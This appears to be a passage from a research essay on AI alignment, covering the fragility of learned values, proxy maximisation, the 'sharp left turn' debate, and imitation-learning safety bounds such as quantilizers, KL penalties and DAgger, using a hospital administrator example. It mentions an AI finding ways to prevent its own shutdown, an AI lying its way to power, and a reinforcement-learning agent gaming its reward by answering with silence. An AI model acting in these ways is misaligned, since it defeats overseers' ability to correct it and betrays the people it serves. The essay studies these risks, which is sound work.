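Katja Grace, a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, objected that the standard examples involve the wrong kind of error. In them, a person writes down what is good and forgets to include boredom or consciousness. Grace compared this to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A machine learning system that has seen many faces will produce an imperfect face, but it probably won't leave out the nostrils. She expected values learned from examples to be wrong in similarly modest ways and so to preserve much more of what people care about than a written list would.

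She also thought the outcome depends on how suddenly an AI gains power. If it takes over the world overnight, its mistakes become permanent. If it gradually becomes a large part of the economy, people can keep correcting it, and what matters is whether they correct it faster than its influence grows. Corporations and political movements already pursue goals that don't match broad human values, and laws and social pressure restrain them with some success.

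Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, replied that the two sides were often debating different propositions. He described value fragility as a measure of sensitivity, meaning how much worse the final outcome gets when someone changes the starting point in a specified way. Fragility is not well defined until someone specifies both the change and what happens afterwards. Altering the goal of a system that maximises relentlessly may have a completely different effect from altering the training data of a system that learns values. The effect may also be completely different if a milder optimiser is given the same flawed goal, such as one that picks at random from among its better options.

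*Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, shows that the harm from a small error depends on what the error changes. Putting a minus sign in front of a description of human values changes about one bit and produces the worst possible outcome. But if value falls smoothly from a single peak, a small shift in the peak loses very little value. Suppose a setting x has the value −(x − 5)², so that 5 is best and scores 0. A copy with its peak at 5.1 loses only 0.01, while a copy with the sign flipped moves x as far from 5 as it can.

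Turner's point doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim, which was about any goals that come to shape the future, however they arose. But the point does mean that "slightly wrong" has to be defined by some measure, since the flipped sign barely changes the text but enormously changes what the system prefers.

### Small errors everywhere and large errors somewhere

On one measure, slightly wrong values are safe even under extreme optimisation. Let V(x) be the true value of option x, and let P(x) be the value the system assigns to it, which researchers call a proxy. Suppose the two never differ by more than u:

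|P(x) − V(x)| ≤ u, for every option x.

Let x* be the option with the highest true value, and let x̂ be the option with the highest proxy value, which is the one a maximiser picks. Then

V(x̂) ≥ P(x̂) − u ≥ P(x*) − u ≥ V(x*) − 2u.

The first and last steps use the limit on the error. The middle step holds because no option has a higher proxy value than x̂. The maximiser therefore loses at most 2u, and it loses that much only if the proxy overrates its choice by u and underrates the best option by u. If outcomes for the hospital range from 0 to 100 and the proxy is never wrong by more than one point, the maximiser ends up within two points of the best possible outcome. The proof doesn't depend on how many options there are or how thoroughly the system searches them.

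So the broadest version of fragility, in which any difference in values leads to disaster, is false. The boredom example still holds because its proxy is far from the true values in at least one case, giving a very high score to a single experience repeated forever, which is worth almost nothing by human standards.

The proof requires a limit on the proxy's worst error over every option the system might ever consider. Training doesn't establish that limit, because it lowers the average error over the situations in the data. A proxy can have a low average error and still be useless to a maximiser.

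For example, a maximiser might choose among a million options using a proxy for their true values. For 999,000 of them, the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the proxy is exactly right. The other 1,000 are ruinous, with a true value of −1,000, but the proxy scores each of them at 110. A maximiser that can search all the options therefore always picks a ruinous one, even though the average error is only 0.001 × 1,110 = 1.11 points. The largest error is 1,110 points, so the bound on the loss is twice that, or 2,220, which is more than the 1,100-point gap between the best option and the worst.

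An imitator copies choices rather than searching for the highest score. Suppose the demonstrator chooses at random among the ordinary options, whose average value is 50. The copy does the same, except that one choice in a thousand comes from the ruinous group. Its average is 0.999 × 50 − 0.001 × 1,000 = 48.95, only about a point worse than the demonstrator's.

A system can also fall in between, for example by having the imitator propose N options and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. A ruinous option always has the highest score when one appears, so the chance of choosing a ruinous option is 1 − 0.999^N.

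| Proposals compared | Chance of a ruinous choice | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure imitation) | 0.1% | 49 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 80 |
| 100 | 9.5% | −6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −596 |
| All million options | 100% | −1,000 |

Comparing ten proposals is much better than pure imitation because it usually finds a good ordinary option, but comparing a hundred is worse than always picking the least valuable ordinary option. With these numbers, the best number to compare is about nine. A developer who didn't know about the ruinous group couldn't work that out, and would see the proxy score keep rising with more comparisons.

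The example is pessimistic in two ways. First, the proxy overrates ruinous options. If it had instead underrated 1,000 excellent ones, the maximiser would only have missed them. A mixture of both kinds of error would hardly help, though, because one badly overrated option is enough for the maximiser to go wrong. Second, the example makes all the imitator's mistakes ruinous, when most real copying errors are probably trivial.

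Pure imitation isn't safe either. A low copying error, measured in probability, limits how often the copy makes a ruinous choice, but even a low rate may be too high if a single such choice is irreversible. Krueger also feared that an imitator might learn to plan towards slightly wrong goals. It would then differ less from a maximiser, because it might search through many options and pick those that score too highly on those goals.

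### Honesty as a limit on action

Carlsmith accepts, for the sake of argument, that slightly wrong values lead to a worthless future when a system pursues long-term outcomes without limit. He argues that developers should avoid building such systems and aim for AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power. He expects this approach to tolerate more error.

He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some other cases. Suppose honesty reliably keeps the first AI from lying its way to power. The second AI may be just as safe, provided the two concepts also agree in the dangerous situations it actually meets. People's ideas of honesty differ in much the same way. If Bob and Sally disagree about a few bizarre hypotheticals, it doesn't follow that Bob will lie in an unusual situation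 where Sally would tell the truth.

Carlsmith compares this to recognising cats. A program can label new photographs correctly even if its concept of a cat is a bit strange and an attacker could construct an image that fools it. Producing the most cat-like image possible requires a more accurate concept, because the image the program rates highest may be one it misjudges. He thinks honesty normally works more like the labelling task. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest action available.

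This seems right as long as those other reasons don't push the system towards the gaps in its concept. Suppose the copied administrator wants revenue and could raise it through a thousand dishonest schemes. A concept of honesty that rules out 99.9% of them leaves one, and a thorough search for revenue will find it. Carlsmith recognises this problem, which alignment researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour. He thinks it is most serious when an AI has many routes to power, so he also wants developers to restrict what the AI can do. He guesses that limits on action are less fragile than goals about outcomes, and says he is open to counterarguments. But he points out that the existing arguments for fragility are about outcomes, and that nobody has made a comparable case that slightly different limits would lead an AI to seize power.

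### Whether values or capabilities generalise further

The copy's error, treated as fixed so far, might grow as the copy becomes more capable and meets situations unlike its training. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares predicted that at some point an AI's abilities will carry over to such situations far better than its good behaviour does. He called this the "sharp left turn".

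Soares argues that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and plan well, so training pulls systems towards general ability from many starting points. But general ability can serve almost any goal, and nothing pulls a system's goals towards what its developers want as strongly. Greater ability can also undo earlier training. An AI that learned to accept being switched off may later realise that it can't finish its work if it is off, and find ways to prevent the shutdown.

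His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured genes that spread, and so gave people appetites for food and sex. When people became clever enough to understand reproduction, they invented condoms so they could have sex without having children, rather than pursuing reproduction for its own sake.

Yudkowsky described the asymmetry more briefly in the same year. When a belief is wrong, he wrote, "reality hits back", because its predictions fail. A goal that fits the training cases but goes wrong elsewhere produces no failed predictions.

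*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), written at the AI company Goodfire, compares an error in learned facts with an error in learned values. Suppose flawed training data teaches a model that answers to logarithm problems usually begin with the digit 2. If the model later uses a wrong logarithm to design a bridge, the simulation fails and the model tracks down its mistake. Now suppose flawed data teaches a model to be nice and also to make people emotionally dependent on it. The model may notice the second goal, but no failed simulation exposes it as a mistake, and whether the model tries to get rid of it depends on its other values.

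The same essay argues that a truly good AI wouldn't get the best training score anyway, because it would sometimes decline to tell the graders what they wanted to hear. This is a serious problem for reinforcement learning, but it applies much less to pure imitation, where an exact copy of a good demonstrator gets the best possible score. The argument about correction does carry over to imitation. If the copy has misunderstood the administrator's accounting, the books won't balance, but they will still balance if it only cares about money slightly more than the administrator did.

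Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues for the opposite view. He thinks it is easier to judge whether an outcome is good than to bring it about, and so good judgement should reach further than ability. He gives five reasons:

- The reward models that score an AI's answers during training are often small additions to a much larger model, yet they work well. Language models also judge ethical situations about as well as people do.
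- A system that is unsure whether something is good can assume that it's bad and avoid it. Uncertainty about how to achieve something is harder to handle.
- Checking a solution is often much easier than finding one, as with mathematical proofs.
- People criticise outcomes far more easily than they produce better ones.
- Young children know what they want long before they can get it.

These are decent reasons to expect AI to understand human values, but weaker reasons to expect AI to act on them. A child who knows what it wants is already motivated by it, whereas a model can judge an action correctly and do something else, as in Reblitz-Richardson's Dana scenario. The comparison with proofs also assumes a reliable checker. Millidge concedes that a reward model may have flaws that a system could find by optimising directly against it, as happens with the maximiser in the example above.

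The two sides disagree about whether a system's learned understanding of what people value will keep governing its choices as it discovers new options. Millidge's argument depends on this premise, and Soares rejects it. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, explains why each position can look obvious. Someone who has no idea how to make a terrible plague can still be firmly against making one, so people can easily have preferences about things they don't know how to do. But that helps only if the preference survives when the AI starts to think about the world in new ways.

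Byrnes thinks much depends on whether people remain involved. If a person reviews each discovery, they can say what they think of the options it opens up, and this feedback can correct the AI's values. If the AI keeps learning by itself, it can test its theories against experiments and its own sense of what fits together, but it can't learn from an experiment whether an outcome is good. He leans towards pessimism about the second case.

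A commenter replied that AI developers specify values in much more detail than evolution did, since language models learn from court judgments, philosophy, and millions of accounts of how people felt about what others did to them. The commenter also expected abilities to improve gradually, so that developers could fix problems in each generation before building the next. Byrnes answered that the good behaviour of existing models couldn't settle the matter, because he was worried about open-ended learning without human help, which those models hadn't yet gone through.

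Carlsmith gives current behaviour more weight. He notes that evolution couldn't have made early humans care about genetic fitness directly, because they had no such concept, whereas language models learn what honesty means early in training. He also objects to treating every case of AI misbehaviour as evidence that alignment is hard while ignoring the many cases where good behaviour carries over to new situations. Soares had said in advance that good answers to moral questions wouldn't reassure him, which seems reasonable because a model's moral judgements can differ from its conduct. Good conduct in unfamiliar situations is better evidence, at least for AI that learns and works in similar ways. Comparing a compressed model's losses in safety and ability is a narrower test, because compression doesn't give the model new options.

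## Which measure of copying error limits harm

Yudkowsky asked how imperfect a safe copy could be, but he didn't specify how to measure the imperfection. The standard measures differ most on rare actions, which include the worst things a careful person might do. A copy can be within a thousandth of a unit of its demonstrator on the measure used in ordinary training and still do something disastrous a million times as often as the demonstrator does.

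### Four measures for one decision

Consider a single situation. Let d(a) be the probability that the demonstrator takes action a, and c(a) the probability that the copy takes it.

Total variation distance is the amount of probability that the copy has moved from some actions to others:

TV = ½ Σ |c(a) − d(a)|, summed over all actions.

If TV is 0.001, no action or group of actions is more than 0.001 likelier under the copy than under the demonstrator.

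Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It has two directions:

KL(d ‖ c) = Σ d(a) ln(d(a) / c(a))

KL(c ‖ d) = Σ c(a) ln(c(a) / d(a))

KL(d ‖ c) averages over the demonstrator's actions, while KL(c ‖ d) averages over the copy's. Both are in nats when computed with natural logarithms.

The largest ratio is the highest value of c(a) / d(a) across all actions. If it is 3, the copy takes no action more than three times as often as the demonstrator does.

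*On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (Xu, Li and Yu, 2019) explains that behaviour cloning minimises KL(d ‖ c). The training loss is the average of −ln c(a) over the demonstrator's recorded actions. With enough recordings, this average approaches KL(d ‖ c) plus a term for how unpredictable the demonstrator is, which training can't change.

Suppose that in some situation the hospital administrator would wipe the patient records with probability one in a billion, and a copy would do so with probability one in a thousand. The copy's other actions have the same relative probabilities as the administrator's. A second copy instead leaves a form unsigned 2% of the time, compared with 1% for the administrator.

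| Measure | Wiping the records | Unsigned form |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| KL(d ‖ c), the rise in training loss | 0.0010 nats | 0.0031 nats |
| KL(c ‖ d) | 0.013 nats | 0.004 nats |
| Largest ratio | 1,000,000 | 2 |

The forgetful copy is ten times worse than the destructive one by total variation. It is three times worse by training loss, so fixing the signature lowers the loss more than fixing the destructive fault does. KL(c ‖ d) sensibly ranks the destructive copy as worse, but only by a small margin. Only the largest ratio ranks it as far worse.

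The training loss does not reflect the disaster because the administrator's recordings almost never contain it. The loss rises only because every other action has become 0.1% less likely than it should be, which adds −ln(0.999), or about 0.001 nats. The increase would be practically the same if the administrator would never wipe the records.

The loss rises more when the copy makes the opposite mistake and almost never does something its demonstrator occasionally does. If the administrator would report a colleague's fraud one time in a thousand and the copy only one time in a billion, the loss rises by 0.013 nats. Ordinary training therefore pushes a copy much harder to keep its demonstrator's rare good deeds than to avoid disasters the demonstrator would not cause.

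### What each measure guarantees about harm

Let h(a) be the harm that action a does, from zero up to a worst possible harm M. The copy's expected harm exceeds the demonstrator's by Σ (c(a) − d(a)) h(a). Only actions that the copy takes more often than the demonstrator can add to this sum. Their differences in probability total TV, and none of them does more harm than M, so

extra expected harm ≤ TV × M.

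If wiping the records costs $1 billion and nothing costs more, the limit on the extra cost is $1 million per decision. The destructive copy almost reaches it, because wiping the records costs the copy an average of $1 million per decision and the administrator $1. If this decision came up a thousand times a day, the copy would wipe the records about once a day and the administrator about once in 2,700 years. To hold the extra cost to $1 per decision, a developer would need to know M and achieve a TV of one in a billion.

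A limit on the largest ratio works differently. If c(a) ≤ k × d(a) for every action, multiplying both sides by h(a) and summing gives

copy's expected harm ≤ k × demonstrator's expected harm.

With k = 2, the copy wipes the records at most twice in a billion decisions. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) uses the same argument to limit how often a model reproduces a protected work. Nobody has to know M or list the harmful actions, because the guarantee relies on the demonstrator avoiding them.

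Cohen and colleagues, who designed the imitator that asks its demonstrator for help, explain why that avoidance matters. They would worry much less about an event whose probability rises from 1% to 2% than about one whose probability rises from one in a billion to 1%. The two increases would add about the same expected harm if the events were equally harmful. But people allow one-in-a-hundred mishaps and work hard to prevent catastrophes, so if a careful person almost never does something, that is evidence that it may be terrible.

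The rarity of an action is only weak evidence that it is harmful. The administrator also almost never opens an email with a line of verse, and a ratio limit would restrict that just as tightly as a harmful action of the same rarity. If the copy has any chance of doing something, however trivial, that the demonstrator would never do, the ratio is infinite. The guarantee is also of little use when the demonstrator's own expected harm is high.

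A low KL(d ‖ c) gives a weaker guarantee than it seems to, similar to that of a low TV. If training loss is 0.001 nats above its minimum, the copy does things the demonstrator never does with a total probability of at most about 0.001, but any of those things could be disastrous.

KL(c ‖ d) does depend on the ratio, but only through its logarithm. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) approximate the divergence from raising a rare action's probability from q to α as α ln(α / q) nats. For the wiped records this is 0.001 × ln(1,000,000), or 0.014, close to the exact figure of 0.013. If the administrator were a thousand times less likely to wipe the records, the divergence from the copy's fault would be only about 50% larger.

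Kwa and colleagues also prove that if a quantity has heavy tails, meaning that extreme values are rare but not exponentially rare, its average can be arbitrarily large even when KL(c ‖ d) is tiny. Their theorem is about reward in reinforcement learning, but it applies equally to harm. Suppose the demonstrator does more than x units of harm with probability 1/x², for every x above 1, so that its average harm is 2 units. If a copy raises the chance of more than a million units to one in a thousand, its average harm is above 1,000, but KL(c ‖ d) is only about 0.02 nats. If another copy raises the chance of more than a billion units to one in a million, its average harm also exceeds 1,000, with a KL(c ‖ d) of only 0.00003 nats. When the tails are light, a small KL(c ‖ d) keeps the extra harm small.

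Vyas and colleagues derive something close to a ratio guarantee from KL(c ‖ d), but only by assuming that the logarithm of the ratio stays near its average. That assumption fails for the destructive copy, which is the kind of case that matters here, because the logarithm is about −0.001 in 999 decisions out of a thousand and 13.8 in the other one.

### How many tests would reveal the difference

The chance that the destructive copy gets through n trials without wiping the records is 0.999ⁿ, so testers need 2,995 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it wipe them at least once. That many trials is easy to run if testers know which situation to test. If they don't, and the situation comes up once in ten thousand ordinary decisions, they need to test about 30 million decisions.

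Showing that a copy is as safe as the administrator is much harder. A developer needs about three billion trials without a disaster to be 95% confident that the disaster rate is below one in a billion. The training loss doesn't help, because a developer who sees a loss of 0.501 nats can't know that 0.500 was attainable.

Real models do behave harmfully at these low rates. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models, without trying to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its likeliest next token, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of the requests. Qwen2.5-7B also complied with 1.6% under the first method but only 64% under the second, so a test with one answer per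 request would have missed the difference between the two models. A language model judged the answers, and even a false alarm rate of one in ten thousand answers would be enough to mislabel many requests. But the same judge found harmful answers from Olmo-3-7B to only 18% of the requests, so false alarms probably don't explain most of the result.

Testers can avoid some of this sampling by making the rare behaviour common. Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, sampled answers from it, and weighted each one by its probability under the original divided by its probability under the unsafe version. If the original wipes the records with probability 0.001 and an altered copy does so half the time, each wipe counts as 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002 of a wipe, and a hundred trials give a decent estimate of the true rate. With 500 samples, the method could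 estimate probabilities of about one in ten thousand. It works only if the unsafe version does the same harmful things as the original and somebody can recognise them.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, which finds the worst fraction of prompts, searches near those for worse ones, and repeats. If each stage keeps the worst tenth, six stages reach behaviour that occurs once in a million prompts. Eshra and colleagues used the method to measure overlong and repetitive answers, which vary in severity. It would be harder to use for wiping the records, because a copy may show no milder signs before it does so.

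### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a way to do better than a demonstrator while keeping the largest ratio within a chosen limit. Her quantilizer ranks the demonstrator's possible actions by how well they serve some goal and keeps the top-ranked actions whose total probability under the demonstrator is q. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to how often the demonstrator would choose it. With q = 1 it imitates the demonstrator, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser.

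The remaining actions had a total probability of q, so dividing each action's probability by q makes the probabilities add up to 1. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so expected harm is at most 1/q times the demonstrator's. A quantilizer with q = 0.1, built on the administrator's true probabilities, would wipe the records at most once in 100 million decisions, even if its goal mistakenly ranked that action first. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the proposal, no other method with the same cap on harm does better at the goal.

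But a developer usually has only a copy of the demonstrator, and a quantilizer built on that copy can multiply its errors too, by up to 1/q. With the destructive copy, q = 0.1 allows a disaster once in a hundred decisions, and q = 0.001 allows one in every decision. Picking the best of N proposals from an imitator can similarly multiply its errors by up to N.

MIRI mentions two further weaknesses of quantilizers. They do badly in repeated games. If a quantilizer makes two separate decisions with q = 0.1, a harm that depends on both choices can become 100 times more likely. They also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results, because the demonstrator's expected harm is then high and the cap on the quantilizer's expected harm is a multiple of it.

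Carey (2019) found in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that quantilization's guarantee is the best available if there is a limit to how much the stated goal can underrate an action, no matter how much it can overrate one. If there is no limit to either error, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

Carey then tested quantilizers on three simple games by training them on the best-scoring fraction of human recordings. Each quantilizer had a flawed goal, such as making a simulated hopping robot lean forward, and Carey measured how well it really played. In all three games the quantilizers beat systems that simply maximised the flawed goal. They clearly beat pure imitation only in the hopping game, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two, including video pinball, the only game in which the guarantee applied. These were small experiments on game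 scores, and the training was inexact, so the results are better evidence about the practical difficulty than about the theory.

### KL limits to an imitator

The more common safeguard in language models is a penalty that keeps the model close to its imitation-trained version during reinforcement learning. This limits KL(agent ‖ imitator), but the developer wants to limit KL(agent ‖ demonstrator). *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* shows that the first can be tiny while the second is infinite, even when the imitator closely copies the demonstrator.

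In the hospital example, an agent that always wipes the records is ln(1 / 0.001) = 6.9 nats from the destructive copy and 20.7 nats from the administrator. A limit of 7 nats from the copy therefore allows the agent to wipe the records every time. The same limit from the administrator would allow it to do so about 37% of the time, which is still unsafe. But if the administrator would never wipe the records, any finite limit from the administrator would rule out wiping them, while the limit from the copy would still allow it.

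A very good imitator can still have this problem, because in an unfamiliar situation it has to allow for actions its demonstrator wouldn't take. The proof in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* uses an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and favours the simple ones. Suppose, for example, that the hospital has never flooded. For each hypothesis about the administrator, there is another that makes the same predictions until the first flood, and then predicts whatever actions would best earn the agent's reward. Recordings made before the flood fit both hypotheses equally well.

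If the alteration takes 20 extra bits to describe, the predictor gives the altered hypothesis about a millionth of the original's weight. After the flood, an agent can follow the altered hypothesis permanently with a total copying error of at most about 14 nats, however safe the administrator is. More recordings reduce the number of simple events that have never happened, but extremely slowly.

The accompanying experiment used a language model, Mixtral, as the imitator. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. When allowed to deviate from the imitator by up to 20 nats over the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either and an empty reply scored as neutral. With a limit of 10 nats, it did this only some of the time. A deviation of 10 nats corresponds to something the imitator would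 do in about one in 22,000 conversations, and it seems unlikely that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly answer a student with silence. An automated judge preferred the original model's teaching to that of the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons. The harm was limited to bad teaching, but the agent did exploit behaviour that the imitator had failed to rule out.

Switching to total variation would make matters worse. An agent allowed a total variation distance of 0.001 would shift that much probability to whatever action scores highest. If that action were wiping the records, the agent would do it one time in a thousand, even if the developer had measured the distance from the administrator rather than from a copy.

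Cohen and colleagues' cautious imitator avoids the problem by keeping the ratio low. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns. As long as the true model is among the plausible ones, the imitator is never more likely than the demonstrator to choose an action itself. When it asks for help, the demonstrator might also choose that action, so in a single decision the action is at most twice as likely as it would be if the demonstrator acted alone.

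In a simulated travel agency with about half a million candidate models, this imitator asked for help at roughly 487 of 32,768 time steps, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The proven guarantee for long runs is much looser. With that simulation's settings, the formula's upper limit on the probability of a one-in-a-billion event is above 1, so it rules nothing out.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, show how to get a ratio guarantee from several models without knowing which are safe. Suppose a developer has three copies of the administrator. Two would wipe the records one time in a billion, and the third would do so one time in a thousand. The method takes a proposal from a randomly chosen copy. The probability of accepting it is the average of the two lowest probabilities the copies assign to that proposal, divided by the average of all three.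 An ordinary action is nearly always accepted, while a proposal to wipe the records is accepted about three times in a million. After R rejections, the method gives no answer.

For any set of harmful outputs, the risk after R rounds is at most R times the average risk of the two safest copies. If that average is one in a billion, ten rounds allow at most one disaster in 100 million decisions. The guarantee helps little if all the copies learned the same fault from the same recordings. Harmless language models may also word their answers so differently that the method often accepts none of them.

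### Accuracy on high-impact actions

A limit on every ratio restricts many harmless oddities along with the few disastrous actions. One participant in the discussion of Christiano's plan suggested concentrating on high-impact actions instead. The system would need to recognise, with probability at least 1 − ε, any action that the person it assists would consider high-impact, and check with that person before taking it. It could then be fairly inaccurate in copying minor actions, such as signing forms.

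The required ε is still very small. If the destructive copy recognises 99% of its attempts to wipe the records, it goes ahead one time in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the administrator's rate. To match the administrator, it could miss only one attempt in a million. If it also wrongly flags 1% of its ordinary decisions, someone has to answer ten needless questions a day. The misses are likely to come at the worst moments, since a copy may be wiping the records because it doesn't see that this is a disaster.

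The same participant thought that a system would need the person's own concepts to recognise high-impact actions in new situations, and that it could acquire those concepts only by learning to pursue the person's goals as the person does. If so, achieving this narrower kind of accuracy is about as hard as making a good copy. Christiano disagreed, and thought that sharing the person's concepts was only one of several ways to generalise well.

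People are also often wrong about which actions are high-impact. If the administrator thinks a change to the backup schedule is routine, a system that has learned the administrator's judgement perfectly won't ask about it.

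## Proofs of how copying error grows over many steps

A mistake can do harm directly, and it can also put the copy in a situation that no recording covers, where it is more likely to make another mistake. This second effect is called compounding error. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved that it can make a copy's total loss grow with the square of the number of steps. Later proofs describe conditions under which the loss grows more slowly, and others under which it grows much faster.

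### Why the loss can grow with the square of the horizon

Suppose the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. The copy disagrees with the demonstrator at an average rate of ε per step in the situations the demonstrator meets. A run lasts H steps, and each step has a loss between 0 and 1.

Now start both of them in the same situation, and let the world respond identically as long as they act identically. Their runs coincide until the copy first disagrees. The chances of disagreement at the separate steps add up to Hε, so the chance of at least one disagreement is no more than that. After the first one, the copy might pay the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, which adds at most H. Multiplying the two gives

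copy's expected cost ≤ demonstrator's expected cost + H²ε.

One factor of H counts the chances to go wrong, and the other counts the steps that a mistake can spoil.

The 99.9% copy of the hospital administrator has ε = 0.001, and a day's work is H = 1,000 decisions. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the expected loss for a copy that never recovers. Its first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t − 1), and it then loses that step and all the later ones. The expected loss over the day is about 368 decisions. If something undoes each error before the next decision, the expected loss is Hε, or one decision.

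| Decisions in a run | Chance of at least one error | Decisions lost if errors are permanent | Decisions lost if each is undone at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 368 | 1 |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 9,001 | 10 |

Between 10 and 100 decisions, the permanent loss grows about ninetyfold, close to the hundredfold that a square law predicts. Growth slows later because the loss can't exceed the length of the run. At 1,000 decisions, H²ε is 1,000, which is the whole run, so the theorem rules nothing out. To use the theorem to guarantee a loss of at most ten decisions a day, a developer would need an error rate of one in 100,000.

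An example by Kääriäinen, cited in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), shows that the growth isn't just an artefact of a loose proof. In the example, a model predicts a sequence of zeros and ones from its own previous output. Each digit depends on the last, so one mistake makes every later digit wrong until a second mistake reverses the error. With an error rate of 0.001 and 1,000 digits, the paper's formula gives about 284 wrong digits.

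Rajaraman and colleagues noticed a gap in the original argument. Ross and Bagnell gave an example of a policy with a small error rate and a loss that grows quadratically with the number of steps. But behaviour cloning wouldn't learn that policy, since it makes no mistakes on their example after seeing a single recording. The example shows that a low error rate is compatible with a large loss, but not whether training would ever produce such a copy.

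Rajaraman and colleagues closed the gap by constructing harder problems. With S possible situations, N recordings and a horizon of H steps, every learning method has a worst case in which its loss is at least about SH²/N. Doubling the horizon quadruples this minimum unless the developer collects four times as many recordings. In a situation that no recording covers, the learner has no data on what the demonstrator would do or where each action leads, so it has to guess.

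A learner can do better if it knows exactly how the world responds to its actions. When the demonstrator is also deterministic, Rajaraman and colleagues' method copies the recorded action wherever there is one. Elsewhere, it chooses actions that keep the overall mix of situations it encounters close to the demonstrator's. Its loss grows with H^1.5 instead of H², where H is the number of steps.

### Recoverability

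The last two columns of the table come from the same error rate. They differ in recoverability, meaning how little one wrong action costs if the demonstrator handles everything afterwards. Ross and colleagues measure it with a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost when the demonstrator takes over at the next step. A small u means that mistakes are easy to repair. They proved that

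copy's expected cost ≤ demonstrator's expected cost + uHε,

where ε is now the copy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself.

The proof compares a series of runs. In the first, the demonstrator takes every step. In the second, the copy takes the first step and the demonstrator takes the rest. Each later run hands the copy one more step, until it takes all H. Handing over a step matters only if the copy and the demonstrator would act differently in the situation the copy has reached, and it then adds at most u. Across all H handovers, the total added is at most uHε.

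For the administrator's copy, with ε = 0.001 over a day, the loss is at most one decision if u = 1 and at most 20 if u = 20. If a mistake can ruin the rest of the day, u is about H, and the bound again grows with the square of H.

ε now measures the copy's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, rather than in the demonstrator's. A copy doesn't learn the demonstrator's skill at repairing mistakes unless the recordings show it. Ross and colleagues trained a program to play Super Mario Bros. by copying a near-optimal planning algorithm. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the recordings never showed what to do when right up against one, and the copy often got stuck there. The planner could easily have gotten unstuck, so the mistakes were recoverable in the formal sense, but the copy's error rate in its own situations was still very high.

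### Asking the demonstrator

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It goes like this:

1. Train a copy on recordings of the demonstrator.
2. Let the copy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new copy, and repeat.

After enough rounds, the data include the situations that the copy's own mistakes produce. At least one of the copies is then guaranteed to lose no more than uHε plus a constant, where ε is the lowest average error that any available policy could achieve on the situations from all the rounds. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uH.

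In a racing game where the kart could fall off the track, plain behaviour cloning didn't improve as a human driver recorded more laps, because the laps were nearly identical and none showed how to recover. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 examples per round. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after fifteen it never did. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which gradually hands control from the demonstrator to the copy, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after twenty rounds.

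DAgger depends on mistakes being recoverable. Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound of SH²/N applies even to learners that can query the demonstrator, so in the worst case asking doesn't help. DAgger also requires letting a flawed copy act before asking what the administrator would have done in its place. That is harmless in a racing game, but in a hospital the early rounds would need a simulation or a person who approves each action.

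### How behaviour cloning can avoid the extra growth

For about fourteen years, most researchers took the square law as the reason to prefer methods like DAgger. Foster, Block and Misra showed in 2024 that behaviour cloning with the usual logarithmic loss can avoid the extra growth without asking the expert for more labels.

Their argument starts from the probability of a whole recording. This is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the world's probability for each response. The world's part is the same for every candidate policy, so the policy that maximises the sum of log π(a | x) is also the one that makes the complete recordings most probable. Standard results in statistics then limit the error over complete runs. For a deterministic demonstrator, the limit given earlier for the average rate of disagreement, a constant times log(|Π| / δ) / n, also holds for the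 chance that the copy disagrees anywhere in a run. If the total reward for a run lies between 0 and R, the loss is at most about

R × log(|Π| / δ) / n,

and H doesn't appear.

This is compatible with the square law because Ross and Bagnell fix the error rate per step, while Foster and colleagues fix the number of recordings, and longer recordings contain more decisions to learn from. Suppose, ignoring the constant, that log(|Π| / δ) is 10 and there are 10,000 recordings. The copy then disagrees at least once in about one run in a thousand, whatever the length of the run. If it disagrees only once in each such run, its error rate per step is about one in 10,000 for runs of ten steps and one in a million for runs of 1,000. A developer who knows only that a copy matches 99.9% of decisions can't claim this benefit. That copy still has a 63% chance of at least one error a day.

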